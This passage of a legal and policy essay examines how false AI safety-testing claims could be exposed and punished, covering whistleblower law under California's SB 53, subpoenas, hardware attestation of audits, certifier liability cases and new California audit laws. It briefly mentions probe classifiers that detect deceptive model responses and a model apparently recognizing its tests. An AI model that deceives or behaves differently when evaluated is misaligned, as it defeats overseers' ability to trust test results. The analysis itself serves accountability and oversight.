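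They suggest adding evidence from inside the model. In work they cite, researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Deception may be rare, however. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a classifier this accurate would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. Outside evaluators also rarely get the access to a model's internals that this method requires.

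A court is unlikely to call a safety conclusion false just because scientists doubt the method behind it. The case against a developer would be stronger if its staff had written that the model seemed to recognize its tests, and the published report left this out. Under *Omnicare*, investors could argue that the omission made the developer's opinion misleading, even if the opinion was sincere.

### Employees who know what happened

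Employees are probably the best source of evidence about skipped tests, because outsiders may not know which records to ask for. Unlike relators, employees who report a breach of SB 53 get no reward, only the law's protection against retaliation.

Early drafts of SB 53 included new whistleblower protections for contractors and board members as well as employees. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed them to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said employees would need a "crystal ball" to prove in advance that a danger would be catastrophic. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrower law because developers feared that wider protection would expose their trade secrets.

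This narrowing matters less for a false testing claim than the criticism suggests. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, and SB 53 made false safety statements a violation. An accountant who noticed the developer had never paid for four of the tests would therefore be protected if she reported it. She would need reasonable cause to believe the developer had broken the law, but not that a disaster would follow.

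SB 53 gives less protection to a researcher who thinks the developer ran its tests honestly but drew the wrong conclusion, a dispute that is also harder to settle with records. When the developer has broken no law, SB 53 protects only researchers who hold one of the covered safety jobs and reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

Contractors generally have neither protection, although LawAI notes that developers often use them for red teaming and safety evaluations. Outside evaluation companies aren't protected either, even if they help a government investigation.

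Protected employees still take a large risk. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a large developer. Employees can also sue, and LawAI expects them to be entitled to damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the remedies in SB 53 ambiguous. The San Francisco Public Press notes that SB 53 doesn't address threats to take back an employee's company shares, which can be worth more than a salary. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

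Proving why an employer fired someone can be as hard as proving what happened to a test. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

The public may learn little even when an employee comes forward. The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so investors and customers can't use that law to get them.

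Congress has not filled these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would protect independent contractors as well as current and former employees. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

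The bill might not protect someone who reports a false testing claim. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out both evaluators contracted to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI law. If a false statement broke SB 53 but no federal law, an employee who reported it would have to argue that it also involved a danger or security weakness that the bill covers.

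### Subpoenas and outside evaluators

Attorneys general and the FTC can subpoena test records before they sue, but a developer may not give them a useful answer. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its demands mostly with public material and redacted messages.

Companies can also withhold confidential communications with their lawyers. This privilege wouldn't cover a test log just because an employee had emailed it to a lawyer, but it could cover the employee's explanation to the lawyer of why four tests were missing. Investigators could question the employee about the facts without asking what the employee told the lawyer.

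Congress may become another source of evidence. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations of AI companies. A committee can subpoena records and question executives in public. It can't award damages, but a plaintiff could use what it publishes.

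Outside evaluators can sometimes discover a problem without a subpoena, but the developer usually decides what they see. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits that OpenAI provided for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, republished by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. METR also used a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong, but few independent groups could pay that much to check a developer's account, and a developer could refuse to give credits to a group it distrusted.

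An evaluator can't tell from its own biology tests whether the developer ran different ones three months earlier. To check, it would need the developer's old records, and the developer would need to have kept the exact version of the model it tested.

### Proving that a test ran on a particular model

Computer hardware could provide some of the missing proof. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to prove that a stated test ran on a stated model without making the developer reveal the model or the auditor reveal the questions. Their system uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. An audit works as follows:

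1. The sealed area starts up with published software. The hardware signs a record of what it loaded, using a secret key that nobody can extract.
2. The developer checks the signature and sends in its encrypted model. The auditor does the same with its test code and questions.
3. Software inside the sealed area computes a "hash" for the model and another for the test. A hash works like a fingerprint, so even a tiny change to the file produces a different one.
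4. The software runs the test and produces a single result.
5. The hardware signs a statement that links both hashes to the result, and the system adds this statement to a public log.

A customer could later ask for similar proof that the model answering her questions has the same hash as the one the auditor tested, so the developer couldn't secretly swap in a different model.

If a developer promised an attestation for each of its eight tests and published only four, anyone could see that four were missing. The developer also couldn't invent a score without breaking the hardware's security. Attestation could therefore settle most disputes over skipped tests and many over misreported results.

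But Schnabl and colleagues tested only a small prototype, running three benchmarks of 500 prompts each on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model scored 51.4% inside the sealed area, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary graphics processor. An auditor who tests a compressed copy is therefore testing a slightly different model from the one customers use.

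The system was also expensive. The paper says it cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics processor, but the prices in the paper ($5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) differ by a factor of about 48. The lower figure matches an ordinary processor without the sealed area. Newer hardware should narrow the gap, perhaps to a factor of five. But Seth and Sankarapu wrote in May 2026 that sealed environments still couldn't run the largest models at a reasonable cost.

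An attestation also can't show that the test was a good one or that the model behaved normally during it. A developer could run a test ten times and publicize the best score, unless a rule required it to disclose every run. The hash covers the model but not necessarily the separate filters that screen customers' requests. Everyone also has to trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in the prototype. Amazon sells access to AI models, so some auditors might prefer a different vendor.

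### Does a certifier answer for a false certificate?

Most buyers will rely on an auditor's word rather than check a hardware signature. An auditor that certifies all eight tests without opening the logs could be liable if the certification is wrong, depending on who was harmed and how.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman bought shoes that Hearst's magazine *Good Housekeeping* had endorsed with its seal, then slipped on her kitchen floor and was injured. She alleged that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that Hearst had either not tested them or tested them carelessly. A California appeals court let her sue Hearst for negligent misrepresentation, although Hearst had neither made nor sold the shoes. The court reasoned that Hearst had to take ordinary care in awarding the seal because it profited from using the seal to encourage people to buy.

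The court rejected Hearst's argument that its endorsement was only an opinion, because an opinion can count as a statement of fact when the speaker claims superior knowledge. An AI auditor that called its certificate merely a professional opinion would face the same problem. But the court refused to make Hearst liable for every defective pair of shoes, because the seal implied only that Hearst had examined samples and found the general design satisfactory. Likewise, a careful AI auditor would not be responsible for everything a certified model did.

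*Hanberry* involved a physical injury. California makes it much harder to sue over lost money. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors sued an accounting firm over its audit of a computer company that later failed. The California Supreme Court held that a careless auditor is generally liable only to its client and to people whose decision it specifically intended to influence. If an AI auditor wrote a careless report to help a hospital choose a model, the hospital could probably sue. A customer who found the same report online would struggle to sue unless the auditor had lied.

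Someone who fell ill because the model was misused might have a case despite never having read the certificate. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), school districts recommended an administrator without mentioning allegations of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and a student there alleged that he had molested her. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue the districts even though her school, not she, had relied on their recommendations. Similarly, an auditor's false certificate could persuade a laboratory to adopt a dangerous model and so endanger people outside the laboratory. The injured person would still have to show that the laboratory would have acted differently without the certificate, and that this would have prevented the injury.

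European courts have considered these questions on a much larger scale. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and surgeons implanted them in hundreds of thousands of women. PIP needed approval of its quality system to sell the implants in Europe, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had granted it. TÜV gave PIP advance notice of all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008, and PIP hid the industrial silicone.

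In a 2017 case about breast implants, the EU's highest court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or examine the manufacturer's business records. But it did have to investigate if evidence suggested that the product might break the rules. The court left national law to decide who could claim compensation. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim that year, then held in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a certifier that had breached its duties. French courts reached conflicting decisions before a Paris appeals court found the certifier, TÜV, negligent in 2021. France's highest civil court left the finding of negligence in place in 2023.

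TÜV had argued that PIP deceived it too. This is a reasonable defense for a certifier that did its job, but comparing how much approved silicone PIP bought with how many implants it sold could have exposed the fraud. An AI auditor could similarly compare the number of tests a developer reports with its computing bills. The EU has since required certifiers to make surprise inspections of medical device makers at least once every five years.

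The FTC may also act against a certifier. In 2014, it accused TRUSTe of skipping annual checks and of continuing to certify websites that described TRUSTe as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008. With the second accusation, the FTC sought to hold TRUSTe responsible for false wording on its clients' websites, although one commissioner dissented on this point. An AI evaluator could face a similar accusation if it gave a developer the phrase "independently verified" for a model it had barely examined.

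### What California will require of AI auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither creates a specific penalty for a false certificate. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering with its Government Operations Agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines such an audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes an audit of whether a developer is following its SB 53 framework, but it may not include an outside group's biology tests of the model.

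AB 1405 has fairly detailed rules on auditor independence. Auditors can't review their own work or have financial interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. The people conducting an audit can't seek a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have stopped them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but the final law has no such waiting period.

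AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the developer a signed report describing any important records or systems it couldn't examine, and to keep its supporting documents for at least ten years. If the auditor never saw the biology logs, it would have to say so. The report could be excellent evidence, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it. A developer could advertise that it had passed an audit and leave out the section on missing access, although that omission might be deceptive.

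If an auditor breaks these rules and has had a chance to fix or contest the problem, the agency can remove it from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fine and gives injured people no new right to sue. The attorney general could probably use the Unfair Competition Law, but if a judge counted one false report as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $2,500. *Hanberry* may matter more to an auditor than AB 1405, because *Hanberry* allows claims for the full cost of an injury.

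SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has until 2028 to develop the criteria. The criteria must address conflicts of interest, and an organization's pay can't depend on the result of its assessment. The state must also set procedures for suspending or removing an organization that makes material misrepresentations in its audit reports.

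Banning fees that depend on an audit's result doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please its client, because the developer can hire a different auditor next year. TRUSTe's history suggests that this incentive matters. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it, perhaps because a lenient certifier attracts companies that need to reassure their users. California could reduce this problem by assigning auditors instead of letting developers choose them, but neither law does.

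No California developer has to hire one of these organizations. The California State Assembly analysis records that legislators, while narrowing SB 53, removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, a year before California auditors have to register.

### Can a certificate protect the developer?

Developers would have a strong reason to seek certification if it protected them from lawsuits. One version of SB 813 would have made certification a complete defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by a certified model. A later version would have required courts to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators dropped both provisions. The final text requires a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from an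 AI system to treat an audit that followed an identified standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

I think this is a sensible compromise. A jury should be able to consider that a developer invited a competent auditor and fixed the problems the auditor found. With complete immunity, an auditor's mistake could have left an injured person unable to recover anything from the developer.

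The same certificate could help the developer in some disputes over false testing claims. An executive who honestly relied on an auditor's finding that all eight tests were complete would have a good defense against an allegation of scienter under the False Claims Act. She could also argue under SB 53 that her belief was reasonable. The FTC could still act. And if the developer had given the auditor fake logs, the certificate would help prove that someone at the company knew the tests were missing.
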